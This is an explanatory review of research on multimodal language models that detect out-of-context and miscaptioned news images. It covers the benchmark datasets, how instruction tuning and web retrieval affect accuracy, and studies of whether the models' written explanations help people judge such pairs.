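# Multimodal language models as judges of out-of-context images: training, retrieved evidence and transfer to new datasets

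## What an out-of-context image is and how a model is asked to judge it

An out-of-context image is a real, unedited photograph paired with a caption about something else. The caption may be true of another event, but it is false as a description of the photograph. This is among the easiest forms of misinformation to produce, since it takes only an existing photograph and a misleading caption. Fact-checkers usually expose it by manually searching the web for earlier appearances of the photograph. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to automate this work with multimodal language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text.

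An out-of-context pair is an unaltered image with a caption that belongs to a different event, person or place. In a typical case from September 2026, a photograph of a person falling from a building circulated as a scene from the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) traced it to a fire on May 9, 2013, in the nine-story Lahore Development Authority building in Pakistan.

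In a closely related case, the miscaptioned image, the caption is about the photograph but falsifies a detail, such as its date or meaning. *VERITE* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a picture of festival grounds covered in garbage. The caption dated the picture to June 2022, after the climate activist Greta Thunberg gave a speech there, but it was from 2015. When a caption describes the image's context correctly, the two make a truthful pair, which many papers call "real" or "pristine".

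It is hard to measure how much visual misinformation takes this form. *AMMeBa* (2024), a large survey of claims that fact-checkers had examined, found that about 80% involved media. Images with a false context outnumbered images with altered content through the end of its data in late 2023, though AI-generated pictures were by then rising fast. LSE's *Seeing is believing* (2025) found that, in election content on social media, cropped, edited or mislabelled visuals were more common than AI-generated ones in Belgium, France and the United Kingdom, but not in the United States. That category is wider than out-of-context images, so it gives only a rough idea of their share.

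Software that detects forged pictures does not help with either kind. *The Paradigm Shift* (Ai, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists unnatural textures, inconsistent lighting and the marks of image generators as the traces that image-only detectors look for. The Lahore photograph has none of these. An image-only detector must also give a picture the same verdict whatever its caption. The festival photograph is truthful with a caption dated 2015 and false with one dated 2022, so the detector will get one of the two pairs wrong. A text-only detector has the same problem when a caption that accurately describes its own event is placed under the wrong picture.

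### How a multimodal language model reaches a verdict

A multimodal language model has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors. A connector converts those vectors into a form the language model can process together with text. The language model then uses the picture and the text to produce an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

In InstructBLIP, the general-purpose model that *SNIFFER* (Qi, Yan and colleagues, 2024) turned into a detector, the connector is a small network called the Q-Former. It has a set of learned query vectors, which gather information from the instruction and the encoder's output through attention, an operation that mixes vectors and gives more weight to the relevant ones. The connector's output to the language model therefore depends on both the instruction and the image.

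Researchers prompt the model for a verdict. The prompt used by Qi and colleagues explains that people spread rumors by illustrating current news with pictures from other events. It then supplies a caption and an image and asks whether the image is "rightly used in the given news context". The model must answer yes, or answer no and name the element that clashes (such as time, place or person), along with what the caption and the image each show. General-purpose models do not reliably follow these instructions. Given a caption about the years in which NASA flew the Saturn V booster, InstructBLIP repeated the dates and gave no verdict.

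Prompting is one of two ways to get better answers from a model. It changes only the input and leaves the model's parameters alone. The researcher can reword the question, add a few solved examples, or ask for step-by-step reasoning. Ai and colleagues define the probability of the label "fake" as the sum of the probabilities that the frozen model assigns to every string that counts as "fake", and they take the label with the larger total as the prediction.

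Instruction tuning changes the parameters themselves. The researcher collects examples that each consist of an instruction $x$, an image $I$ and the desired answer $a$, and then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make those answers more probable. In the usual form, training minimizes

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(a_t \mid I, x, a_{<t}),$$

where $a_t$ is the answer's token number $t$ and $a_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. Training may update the whole model or only a small part of it, such as the connector. Afterwards the model tends to follow the required format, and it has also had thousands of chances to pick up what distinguishes false pairs from truthful ones in that particular collection. That second effect cuts both ways. Xiao, Han and colleagues (2025), in *XFacta*, warn that tuned detectors often carry the biases of their training data and cope badly with new kinds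 of misinformation. Prompting avoids this particular risk, at the price of relying on whatever a general model happens to know.

### What a web search can add

Often neither method is enough, because the information needed is in neither the picture nor the model. Qi and colleagues point out that news photographs of a public figure giving a speech look much the same from one event to the next, and a model's knowledge is limited to its training data. Many detectors therefore search the web and add the results to the input.

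Such evidence can help establish whether the event in the text took place and whether the image belongs to that event, which Xiao and colleagues treat as separate questions. Which question a search can settle depends on its input and the results it returns.

Image-to-text retrieval searches with the picture and collects text from pages where it has appeared. For the Lahore photograph, it should find news reports from Pakistan in 2013, which contradict the caption directly. Text-to-image retrieval searches with the caption and collects images that accompany similar text. Here it would return photographs of the Twin Towers, which the detector could compare with the building in the post. Text-to-text retrieval searches with the caption for text about the claimed event. It would return many accurate pages confirming that people fell from the towers on September 11, but these wouldn't help the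 detector judge the photograph. For a post about an invented event, though, text-to-text retrieval may be the most useful of the three.

Some systems also use visual entities, which are the names of people, places or events that an image-recognition service attaches to a picture. These take less computation to process than whole web pages, but they can be too generic to show whether an image is out of context.

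If a detector is tested this way today, a search with the Lahore photograph might well return the fact-check by Lead Stories, and the detector could copy its conclusion without verifying anything. Retrieved text that already contains the answer is called leaked evidence. Xiao and colleagues guard against it by excluding results from the sites they used to build their dataset.

### NewsCLIPpings: false pairs made by software

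Training a detector takes thousands of labeled image-caption pairs, far more than fact-checkers have published in usable form. *NewsCLIPpings* (Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach, 2021) instead builds them from captioned photographs in The Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and The Washington Post. A photograph with its own caption is a truthful pair. False pairs are made automatically by replacing the photograph with one from another story.

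The swap has to be a plausible one, because random swaps are far too easy to spot. CLIP is a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs to give matching pictures and texts similar vectors. It picked the right photograph for a news caption from among five, four of them random, 97.4% of the time. Luo and colleagues therefore chose substitutes by similarity:

- the picture that best matches the caption, by CLIP's score;
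- the picture whose own caption is most similar to the given one;
- a picture of the same person in a different setting;
- a picture of the same type of scene at a different event.

For example, a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant after the earthquake and tsunami in Japan was paired with a photograph of a highway destroyed by an earthquake in Chile. The two stories in a swap are at least 30 days apart, and their captions share no named entities, except in the person matches. A final filter removed weak substitutes until CLIP, without further training, scored the true picture higher than the substitute exactly half the time.

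Most later studies use the balanced version, which mixes the four methods in equal parts and has 71,072 training pairs, 7,024 validation pairs and 7,264 test pairs. Every caption appears twice, once with its own photograph and once with a substitute, so a model can't work out the label from the caption alone. The images are not balanced in this way, but a version of CLIP given only the images reached just 52.9% accuracy. Earlier datasets, made by editing names in the text, were easier to solve without the image. In one of them, TamperedNews, the task was to choose which of two articles went with an image. Luo and colleagues trained a text-only model that chose correctly 90% of the time on one set of altered names, compared with 93% for the original system, which also used the image.

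The weakness of NewsCLIPpings is that its image-caption pairs are synthetic and were not made to deceive anyone. Xiao and colleagues object that such pairs miss the strategies of people who spread misinformation. Later experiments also showed that simple similarity measures can solve much of the benchmark.

### Reading the accuracy figures

Half of the pairs in the balanced version are false, so guessing scores 50%. A detector that ignores its input and answers "truthful" for a share $p$ of all pairs will be right on a share $p$ of the truthful pairs and $1-p$ of the false ones, which averages to one half for any $p$.

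Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether a detector tends to label items as truthful or false. Most papers therefore also report real accuracy, the share of truthful items that the detector labels correctly, and fake accuracy, the same share for false items. In tests by Qi and colleagues, InstructBLIP without any tuning accepted nearly every item as truthful, with a real accuracy of 90.3%, a fake accuracy of 4.6% and an overall accuracy of 47.4%.

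People lean the same way, though less severely. Luo and colleagues showed 200 pairs to crowd workers, with five workers per pair, and told them not to use a search engine. The workers were right 65.6% of the time overall, with 96.2% on truthful pairs and only 35.0% on false ones. They did worse on pairs for which they said a search engine would have helped (58.9%, against 76.0% on the others), which hints that a lack of information was much of their problem.

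### The consistency-checking network

Abdelnabi, Hasan and Fritz (2021), in *Open-Domain, Content-based, Multi-modal Fact-checking of Out-of-Context Images*, collected web evidence for a model to use in judging each image-caption pair in the balanced version of NewsCLIPpings. They submitted the image to Google's image-recognition service, which returned a list of visual entities and up to 20 pages containing the picture. A crawler then visited each page, found the picture by its address or by comparing image content, and copied its caption and the page title. They also ran a Google image search with the pair's caption and kept up to ten results. Detectors in later studies often reuse this collection, but it is incomplete. Qi and colleagues, who used part of its text, count evidence for fewer than 60% of the pairs.

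Their detector, the consistency-checking network or CCN, predates the use of multimodal language models for this task and produces no text. It compares like with like: the caption with the text that the image search found, and the image with the pictures that the caption search found. The difficulty is that many search results are irrelevant. CCN handles this with a memory for each type of evidence. If $q$ is the vector for the item under test, each piece of evidence $j$ has one vector $m_j^a$ for matching and another $m_j^c$ for content, and the network computes

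$$p_j = \mathrm{softmax}_j(q^\top m_j^a), \qquad o = \sum_j p_j\, m_j^c + q.$$

The weights $p_j$ add up to one, and evidence that matches the item more closely gets a larger weight. CCN joins the resulting vectors $o$ to CLIP's comparison of the image with its caption, and a small classifier uses the combined result to estimate the probability that the pair is false.

CCN reached 84.7% accuracy on the test set, with 84.8% on fake items and 84.5% on real ones. CLIP, trained on the same task without web evidence, reached 66.1%. Averaging the similarity between the item and all its evidence gave 70.6%, so both the search and the selective weighting of evidence contributed to CCN's accuracy.

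Both searches contributed. In an early version of the network that scored 73.5%, removing the retrieved images cut accuracy to 62.5%, removing the retrieved captions cut it to 57.4%, and removing the visual entities lowered it by less than two points. Abdelnabi and colleagues also checked for a shortcut, a surface pattern that predicts the label without checking the facts. A search for a truthful pair may return the article it came from, and the network could learn to detect that match. When they deleted exact matches from the same website for truthful pairs and retrained the network, accuracy fell from 84.2% to 80.3%. Better text and image features later made up the loss. They conclude that the network does more than spot exact copies, which seems fair, although copies on other websites remained. A model that saw only the evidence, without the pair, scored 53.4%, so the search results alone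 did not reveal the label.

Eight crowd workers who saw the same evidence as CCN averaged 81.0% on 100 test pairs, and CCN scored 80% on those pairs. The workers' average is well above the 65.6% in the earlier study, though that study used different workers and pairs. About 12% of the examples remained hard to verify, in some cases because the image search found nothing.

Even so, 84.7% accuracy would not be enough for CCN to run unattended. Abdelnabi and colleagues warn that truthful posts far outnumber false ones in real life. If 100 posts in 10,000 were false, a detector as accurate as CCN would flag about 85 of them and about 1,535 truthful posts, so roughly one flag in nineteen would be right. CCN can show which evidence it weighted most, but it gives moderators no written explanation. That was a large part of why Qi and colleagues turned to language models.

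### VERITE: a test built from fact-checks

Papadopoulos and colleagues built their dataset, VERITE, because detectors could do well on existing tests without comparing image and text. On a widely used set of Twitter posts, their image-only model scored 83.7%, while their best model with both inputs scored 80.5%. On COSMOS, a test set drawn partly from the fact-checking site Snopes, a text-only model scored 72.6%, while its counterparts with both inputs scored 66.9% and 61.8%. One cause was the inclusion of false claims paired with merely decorative pictures, such as a claim about dead people voting beside a loosely related photograph. In such pairs the falsehood is in the text alone, and VERITE excludes them.

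The team collected 338 articles about miscaptioned images, 260 from Snopes and 78 from Reuters. Each article supplied a photograph, the false caption and the true one. The researchers removed words such as "allegedly" that could reveal the answer, and rewrote the true and false captions in the same style. For example, a photograph of a collapsed railway bridge forms a truthful pair with its correct caption, which places the collapse near Murmansk in June 2020, and a miscaptioned image with the claim that the bridge fell in 2022 during the Russia-Ukraine war. To make the out-of-context pair, they kept the correct caption but replaced the photograph with a similar one from Chile, which they found by searching Google Images for "collapsed railway bridge".

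VERITE contains 338 truthful, 338 miscaptioned and 324 out-of-context items. The miscaptioned items are real misinformation that circulated, while the researchers constructed the out-of-context ones themselves, though more carefully than the automatic swaps in NewsCLIPpings. VERITE's labels don't fully match those of other datasets. Xiao and colleagues count an image as out of context when it comes from a different event than the one in the text, so the bridge with the war caption would qualify. The Lahore photograph would too, although it would probably count as miscaptioned under VERITE's scheme. An "out-of-context" score on one dataset may therefore measure something different from the same score on another.

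Each original photograph appears once in a truthful pair and once in a miscaptioned one, and true captions appear once with the right photograph and once with the wrong one. This is meant to defeat detectors that look at only the image or only the text, and it worked reasonably well. The best detector in the study classified 52.1% of items correctly, where guessing among the three classes would give about a third. With the same training data, the text-only version got 43.7% and the image-only version 34.8%.

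The protection weakens when researchers use only part of the dataset. Each false caption appears only once. On just the truthful and miscaptioned items, a text-only model scored as high as 64.8%, while its two counterparts that used both text and image scored 64.5% and 58.4%. Papadopoulos and colleagues advise against such two-way tests, particularly for miscaptioned images. The score from always giving the same answer also changes with the items used. Always answering "truthful" gets 51.1% on the truthful and out-of-context items, and always answering "false" gets 66.2% when the two false classes count as one.

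## SNIFFER: instruction tuning a general model into a detector

In March 2024, Qi and colleagues released SNIFFER, the first attempt to turn a general multimodal language model into a detector of out-of-context images through instruction tuning. They also wanted it to explain its verdicts, which existing models did badly. One of their test captions reports that Jeffrey E Thompson pleaded guilty to funding a shadow campaign to help Vincent C Gray become mayor. The photograph shows Harry Thomas Jr., a third man. InstructBLIP and GPT-4V (OpenAI's GPT-4 with image input) both detected that the photograph showed the wrong person, but misidentified him as Gray, who is named in the caption.

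Other general models made up details. Given the caption about the Saturn V booster, LLaVA-Adapter-V2 wrote that the caption referred to the Apollo 11 mission, and Woodpecker dated the launch in the picture to the 1980s. Qi and colleagues suspect this happens because the text and image in the training data almost always describe the same event, so the models were rarely trained on mismatched pairs.

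### Two stages of training

SNIFFER starts from a version of InstructBLIP whose language model is Vicuna-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters. Qi and colleagues froze both Vicuna and the image encoder $E$ and trained only the Q-Former $Q_\theta$, the connector between them. The probability of each answer token in the training loss is then

$$p_\theta(a_t \mid I, x, a_{<t}) = p_{\text{Vicuna}}\big(a_t \mid Q_\theta(E(I), x),\, x,\, a_{<t}\big).$$

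Training updates only $\theta$, here the Q-Former's parameters, so it affects Vicuna's answers only through the vectors that the Q-Former passes on. This takes little compute; both stages together took 16 hours on four Nvidia A100 processors. Because Vicuna's own parameters don't change, it handles text-only questions exactly as it did before.

The first stage of training teaches InstructBLIP to name the people in news photographs. Before that, it named someone in only 27% of its descriptions of news pictures with people in them, and otherwise used words such as "man" or "woman". This is a serious handicap on NewsCLIPpings, where the false pair often differs from the true one only in which politician is shown. Qi and colleagues therefore trained the Q-Former on about 368,000 news photographs with their original captions, excluding those in the validation and test sets. Each example contains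 a request for a brief description, in one of eleven wordings generated by ChatGPT, and the target answer is the original caption.

The second stage trains the model to give a verdict and explain it. NewsCLIPpings labels each pair as true or false but doesn't record what is wrong with the false ones, so Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 to supply that information. For each false pair, they gave GPT-4 the caption under test, the photograph's original caption and a rough description of the photograph by InstructBLIP, but not the photograph itself. They then asked it for the single most likely inconsistency.

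One of the solved examples in Qi and colleagues' prompt to GPT-4 runs as follows:

- the caption under test is about Urs Rohner, chief executive of Credit Suisse, at a panel session in Bern;
- the photograph's own caption is about Chris Huhne, one of the ministers due to address a Liberal Democrat conference;
- InstructBLIP describes a man in a suit and tie at a podium, apparently giving a speech;
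- the inconsistency is in the person, who is Urs Rohner in the caption and Chris Huhne in the image.

A template turns such a result into the training answer that the image is wrongly used in a different news context and that the person differs, with Rohner in the caption and Huhne in the image. SNIFFER has to produce this answer without the photograph's original caption.

GPT-4 wrote 35,536 of these answers, one for each false pair in the balanced training set. Qi and colleagues added the same number of truthful pairs, all with the same answer, which says that the image is rightly used. They trained the model on this combined set for ten epochs.

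The method is a clever way to get thousands of written explanations without paying fact-checkers, but their quality depends on the captions they are based on. GPT-4 may pick a difference that isn't visible in the photograph, such as a date, and a model trained on such answers may learn to assert details it can't see. The truthful pairs come with no explanations. Because GPT-4 had to name exactly one inconsistency, SNIFFER learned to name only one, which mattered when people later tried to use its explanations.

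### From a pair to a verdict

At test time, SNIFFER works in three steps. In the internal check, the tuned model receives the image, the caption and a list of visual entities. For the Thompson caption, the list included the name Harry Thomas Jr, so the model did not have to recognize his face unaided.

The external check uses image-to-text retrieval, and Vicuna decides whether the retrieved text supports the caption. Here the search returned headlines about Thomas's three-year sentence and his letter of apology to the judge, but nothing about Thompson. Vicuna then reads the results of both checks together with the caption and writes the final verdict and explanation. There is no fixed rule for cases where the checks disagree.

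The second and third steps use the frozen Vicuna on text, so the tuning directly affects only the first step. If the search finds nothing, the verdict depends heavily on the first step. In one case, the caption described people cheering and taking pictures as the pope arrived in Ciudad Juarez, but the photograph showed a similar scene from a different event. The search returned no pages, and SNIFFER accepted the pair. GPT-4V rejected it because the man in the picture was not dressed as a pope.

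### What each part contributed

SNIFFER reached 88.4% accuracy on the NewsCLIPpings test set, against 84.7% for the consistency-checking network. Qi and colleagues also ran an ablation, adding SNIFFER's components step by step. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Version | All | Fake | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned InstructBLIP | 47.4 | 4.6 | 90.3 |
| News captions only (stage 1) | 49.3 | 9.4 | 89.2 |
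| Out-of-context tuning only (stage 2) | 82.5 | 75.3 | 89.7 |
| Both stages | 83.1 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| Stage 2 and visual entities | 87.6 | 83.9 | 91.3 |
| Both stages and visual entities | 88.2 | 84.9 | 94.0 |
| Both stages, visual entities and web text | 88.4 | 86.9 | 91.8 |
| Untuned, with web text | 84.5 | 92.9 | 76.0 |

Out-of-context tuning made by far the largest difference, raising accuracy by 35 points, almost entirely because the model began to reject false pairs. The model tuned in both stages nearly matched the consistency-checking network without any web information, while that network used retrieved text and images. The first stage used five times as many pairs as the second but added only 0.6 points to the accuracy reached with the second stage alone.

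Tuning also required relatively little data. With a tenth of the training pairs, a version tuned only in the second stage roughly matched earlier detectors that used no web evidence, and with a quarter it beat them.

The ablation can't separate the possible sources of the 35-point gain. Some of it must come from learning to answer the question at all, since the untuned model sometimes gave no verdict. Some may come from learning to spot implausible combinations of people, places and events. But the same automatic swaps produced the training and test pairs, so the model could also have learned patterns specific to the swapping procedure. SNIFFER scored 74.0% on the truthful and out-of-context items of VERITE.

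Visual entities added about 5 points to each tuned version. The web text then added only 0.2 points, or about 15 of the 7,264 pairs. This is surprising because the same text raised the untuned model from 47.4% to 84.5%.

Part of the explanation is that fewer than 60% of the pairs had any web text, so the external check had no text to use for the rest. The text that was available was often noisy. A search with a truthful photograph may return pages unrelated to its caption, and Vicuna then tends to conclude that the caption is unsupported. This fits the last row of the table, where the untuned model with web text caught 92.9% of the false pairs but wrongly rejected about a quarter of the truthful ones. Web text had a similar but smaller effect in the full system, raising fake accuracy by 2.0 points and lowering real accuracy by 2.2.

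The 0.2-point gain from web text also depends on the order in which Qi and colleagues added the components. The visual entities come from the same reverse image search as the web text, so the version that scored 88.2% was already using the web. Once the model has the name Harry Thomas Jr, a headline about Harry Thomas adds less. They report no result for a tuned model with web text but without visual entities, and that comparison might well have shown a larger gain. The 0.2 points therefore measure what web text adds on top of visual entities, not the full value of searching the web.

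Even the sign of this gain is uncertain. On a balanced test set, overall accuracy must equal the mean of fake and real accuracy. Six of the eight rows pass this check, allowing for rounding. The two that matter most here do not:

$$\frac{84.9 + 94.0}{2} = 89.45 \neq 88.2, \qquad \frac{86.9 + 91.8}{2} = 89.35 \neq 88.4.$$

If the class scores are right and the totals wrong, the web text lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. A later rerun gives some reason to trust the final total. Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych (2025), in *COVE*, tested SNIFFER with the newer language model Llama 3 in place of Vicuna and also got 88.4%. Their class scores, 84.4% on false pairs and 92.3% on truthful ones, do average to that total. Because they changed the language model, their result can't show which of the original numbers is wrong. Whichever numbers are right, the web text made almost no difference to the tuned model's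 overall accuracy.

The 84.5% for the untuned model with web text needs caution as well. Suppose 60% of the pairs had text and the model judged every one of those correctly, while doing no better than chance on the others. Its accuracy would be

$$0.6 \times 100\% + 0.4 \times 50\% = 80\%.$$

The reported figure is higher than this ceiling. Perhaps more than 60% of the test pairs had text, or the row covers only pairs with text. A failed search may also correlate with the label, though the evidence-only version of the consistency-checking network scored 53.4%, which suggests that any such signal is weak. If the row covers an easier set of pairs, it overstates how close an untuned model with a search engine came to SNIFFER.

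### Scoring the explanations

To check whether SNIFFER's reasons were correct, Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 to write reference answers for the false test pairs, in the same way as for the training set. They then compared SNIFFER's reasons with these answers on the type of element that clashed, the name in the caption and the name in the image.

After out-of-context tuning, the model left out the two names somewhat more often, but the details it gave agreed better with the references. Out-of-context tuning with visual entities raised the match on the type of element by 44%, while the first stage contributed 4%. Names from the caption matched 17% better than names from the image, as expected, since the model can copy names from the caption but has to recognize or look up those from the image.

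Qi and colleagues conclude that the model found real clues to the inconsistencies and was not merely fitting the labels. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the references are GPT-4's guesses from the captions and SNIFFER had trained on 35,536 answers of this kind. A higher score could partly reflect better imitation of GPT-4's habits, such as a preference for naming a person over a place. Human-written reasons for a few hundred pairs would have made a stronger test.

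### The comparison with GPT-4V

GPT-4V was the best-known multimodal model at the time and, by most estimates, many times larger than SNIFFER. Qi and colleagues gave both models the same prompts on 400 random test pairs, half of them false. SNIFFER classified 86.8% correctly and GPT-4V 75.5%.

Nearly all of that lead came from truthful pairs. SNIFFER accepted 189 of the 200 and GPT-4V only 148, but they caught nearly the same number of false pairs, 158 and 154. GPT-4V rejected one truthful caption, about passengers stranded outside Guangzhou railway station, because the crowd looked too orderly and no platforms or trains were visible. Tuning on thousands of truthful pairs is a good way for a model to learn that news photographs often leave out things their captions mention.

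However, SNIFFER also used search results. For the Guangzhou picture, its search found pages about passengers stranded there by snow around the Chinese New Year. GPT-4V's published explanations refer only to the picture and the caption. Qi and colleagues take the result as proof that a smaller model made for one task can beat a larger general one. The result supports that for the complete system, including its searches, but it doesn't isolate the effect of tuning. SNIFFER's 79.0% on these false pairs was also well below the 86.9% reported for the full test set, a large gap for a random sample of 200. GPT-4V dates from 2023, so the comparison doesn't show how current general models would do.

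### Do the explanations help people?

Qi and colleagues also tested SNIFFER's explanations on ten people. Each judged 20 image-caption pairs as fake or real, then read SNIFFER's verdict and explanation and judged again. Before reading, they called 69% of the items fake. Luo and colleagues' crowd workers had caught only 35.0% of false pairs, about half that figure, but Qi and colleagues note that people label more items fake when they know they are annotating data. After reading, the participants changed 87% of their mistaken judgments and became more confident in 42% of the cases they had first judged correctly.

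These numbers show that the explanations were persuasive, but not that they were good. All 20 items were false and SNIFFER had correctly identified every one, so a participant could have scored 100% by believing whatever the system wrote, or by ignoring the explanation and copying the verdict. The study can't rule out such copying because no participant saw a verdict without an explanation.

A useful explanation should convince people when the verdict is right and leave them doubtful when it is wrong, so testing one requires wrong verdicts. Two studies, one before SNIFFER and one after, included wrong verdicts but used text claims instead of images. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), crowd workers judged claims that other people had written to be deceptive. Some of the workers saw an explanation by ChatGPT, which was right about 78%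 of the claims. *Beyond Detection* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used claims from Snopes. Its system, ED2D, has several copies of GPT-4o debate a claim with the help of Wikipedia, and shows people the debate. The table gives the percentage of human judgments that were correct.

| Claims | No help | With AI explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, AI right | 61 | 87 |
| Si and colleagues, AI wrong | 49 | 35 |
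| Han and colleagues, false claims, AI right | 63.6 | 80.4 |
| Han and colleagues, false claims, AI wrong | 59.6 | 42.0 |
| Han and colleagues, true claims, AI right | 67.4 | 81.2 |
| Han and colleagues, true claims, AI wrong | 68.8 | 52.0 |

In the study by Han and colleagues, wrong explanations lowered participants' accuracy about as much as right ones raised it. Participants knew that some explanations might be unreliable and earned bonuses for correct answers, but they still followed the system whether it was right or wrong. A wrong explanation also reduced the benefit of reading a correct one by a professional. For false claims, people who read only the Snopes article were right 81.2% of the time, compared with 68.0% for those who also read ED2D's mistaken debate.

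If these effects held for every claim, ED2D's explanations would still improve people's judgment overall as long as the system was right more than about 55% of the time. It was right on 77.9% of the Snopes claims. But the benefit would come from people repeating the verdicts of a system that is usually right, and the explanations would do little to help them catch its errors.

In *MAD-Sherlock*, Lakara, Channing and colleagues (2024) tested a system in which multimodal models debate whether an image-caption pair is out of context. Each participant judged ten pairs before and after reading the system's explanations, and the system was right on 80% of them. Average human accuracy rose from 60.3% to 76.7%. Participants who copied every verdict would have reached 80%, so most of this gain could have come from trusting the system. The journalists in the study reached 82.2%, so at least some of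 them must have overruled a wrong verdict. Lakara and colleagues don't report results separately for right and wrong verdicts, so we can't tell how often this happened.

Tonglet and colleagues tested SNIFFER's explanations with another method that made copying the verdict useless. They took 30 photographs with false captions that the detector had correctly rejected and prepared three new captions for each. Of these 90 captions, 22 were accurate and 68 were not. Three students judged them, first knowing only that the old caption was false and then with SNIFFER's explanation of why. The verdict on the old caption did not show whether a new one was true, so the students had to use the information in the explanation.

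After the students read SNIFFER's explanations, their accuracy by majority vote rose from 38.9% to 60.0%, still below the 75.6% they would have scored by calling every caption false. The explanations also turned some correct answers into wrong ones. Three other students received summaries from COVE, a detector that Tonglet and colleagues built to work out a photograph's full context before judging any caption. Their accuracy rose from 34.4% to 85.6%, and none of their correct answers became wrong.

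The likely cause is the training data. SNIFFER learned to report one clash, which is often enough to reject the current caption but not the next one. For a photograph of a border fence in Hungary with an old caption about the Guantanamo Bay prison camp, SNIFFER's internal check reported that the location was wrong. COVE also gave the date, the village and the people in the picture. This explanation is convincing, but the size of the difference is uncertain, since there were only six students and the images were chosen because COVE had found plenty of context for them.

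Another remedy is to show people the retrieved pages. In a study by Si and colleagues, participants judging claims that ChatGPT got wrong were right 54% of the time when they read Wikipedia passages and 35% when they read ChatGPT's explanation. Participants took about two and a half minutes per claim with the passages and one minute with the explanations. Showing them both did not make them more accurate than showing the passages alone.

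People seem to want the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 participants AI verdicts on text claims, including some deliberately wrong verdicts, with two source documents they could click to open. Whether the verdict was right or wrong, participants most often named the documents as the most useful information. They used the documents less when the system also supplied a written explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed.

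## Later trained detectors: ranked evidence, rewritten evidence and reasoning chains

SNIFFER gave its language model unsorted text from an image search and trained it on answers that each named a single inconsistency. Trained detectors since 2025 have changed how the evidence is prepared, what the training answers contain, or both. Some select and rewrite the retrieved text before judging the image and caption. Others learn from longer written arguments that cover the caption, the image and the evidence in turn.

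### E2LVLM: one item of evidence, rewritten

An image search returns useful and useless text mixed together, often in fragments such as page titles. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *E2LVLM*, tried to solve this with Qwen2-VL-7B, an open multimodal model with about 7 billion parameters. They reused the web evidence that Abdelnabi and colleagues had collected for NewsCLIPpings. Their detector, released in February 2025, works in four steps:

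1. Qwen2-VL receives the photograph and all the text that the image search found, and picks the single most relevant item.
2. It rewrites that item as a coherent sentence that fits the photograph. If the search found no text, it describes the photograph instead.
3. From the pictures that the caption search found, the system keeps the best match by vector similarity.
4. A tuned copy of Qwen2-VL receives the photograph, the caption, the rewritten text and the retrieved picture. It answers yes or no and then explains its answer.

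For the Lahore photograph, the first step might pick a 2013 headline about the fire rather than the title of an unrelated page, and the second might rewrite that headline as a full sentence describing the picture.

The second step is somewhat risky because a model that rewrites a headline can drop or invent a detail. Wu and colleagues support the step with plots in which the rewritten text lies closer to the photograph in vector space than the original text did. But any plain description of the photograph would also lie close to it, so closeness doesn't show that the rewritten text kept the right date or name. Where the search found nothing, the "evidence" is only a description of the photograph and adds no outside information. This could apply to more than two in five pairs, by Qi and colleagues' count of the same collection.

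Qwen2-VL itself wrote the explanations in the training data from the photograph, the caption and the rewritten evidence. Unlike GPT-4's answers for SNIFFER, these explanations use only material that the detector also has at test time.

Wu and colleagues then tuned the model with LoRA, a method that leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two small trainable matrices:

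$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ is $d \times d$, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times d$. Training then adjusts $2dr$ numbers instead of $d^2$, which is far fewer when $r$ is small. Training needed only two epochs on four consumer graphics cards.

E2LVLM reached 89.9% on the NewsCLIPpings test set, 1.5 points above SNIFFER, using a language model about half the size. The table shows what each component added, in percent.

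| Version | All | Fake | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Qwen2-VL | 69.1 | 54.4 | 83.9 |
| Untuned, with all web text | 76.7 | 68.0 | 85.3 |
| Tuned, no web text | 78.9 | 73.8 | 84.2 |
| Tuned, with all web text | 83.0 | 77.1 | 88.9 |
| Tuned, with one selected item | 87.7 | 86.5 | 88.7 |
| Tuned, with the item rewritten | 88.5 | 87.7 | 89.1 |
| The same, with explanations in training | 89.9 | 90.3 | 89.4 |

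Selecting one item of evidence helped more than adding the unsorted text, and the gain came entirely from false pairs. Rewriting the evidence added only 0.8 points, or about 58 test pairs.

E2LVLM doesn't use visual entities. Unsorted web text added 4.1 points to its tuned model's score, and selected and rewritten text added 9.6. In SNIFFER, which already had visual entities, web text added only 0.2 points. The two systems use different language models, so these gains are only roughly comparable.

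The detector became less accurate when Wu and colleagues gave it two or three items of evidence instead of one, even when they chose the items at random. They attribute the drop to irrelevant text. However, a larger random draw is also more likely to include a useful item, so the model probably has trouble finding one relevant sentence among several.

Tuning mattered more than size, as a tuned model with 2 billion parameters scored 81.4% and an untuned one with 72 billion scored 79.8%. E2LVLM's improvement over SNIFFER on NewsCLIPpings nearly vanished on VERITE. It scored 74.4% on VERITE's truthful and out-of-context items, 0.4 points higher than SNIFFER, a difference of about three items out of 662.

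### HiEAG: the same steps with a second model

In November 2025 the same four researchers published a closely related detector, *HiEAG* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which splits the external check into reranking, rewriting and judging. To rerank, a multimodal model receives the image-caption pair and a list of retrieved texts, and returns the number of the most helpful one. It then rewrites that text as a sentence with the same meaning. A tuned model judges the pair using this sentence as evidence.

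As in SNIFFER's training set, the truthful pairs all have the same short answer, and only the false pairs have a written reason. The model that wrote the reasons also had to give a verdict, and Wu and colleagues reran it until the verdict matched the known label. Untuned Qwen2-VL with unsorted web text rejected only 68.0% of false pairs, so many of the training reasons may come from a second or later attempt.

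With Qwen2-VL, HiEAG's published accuracy is again 89.9%. Every row of its ablation matches E2LVLM's exactly, although E2LVLM trained for two epochs and HiEAG for five. The Qwen2-VL results therefore can't count as independent confirmation.

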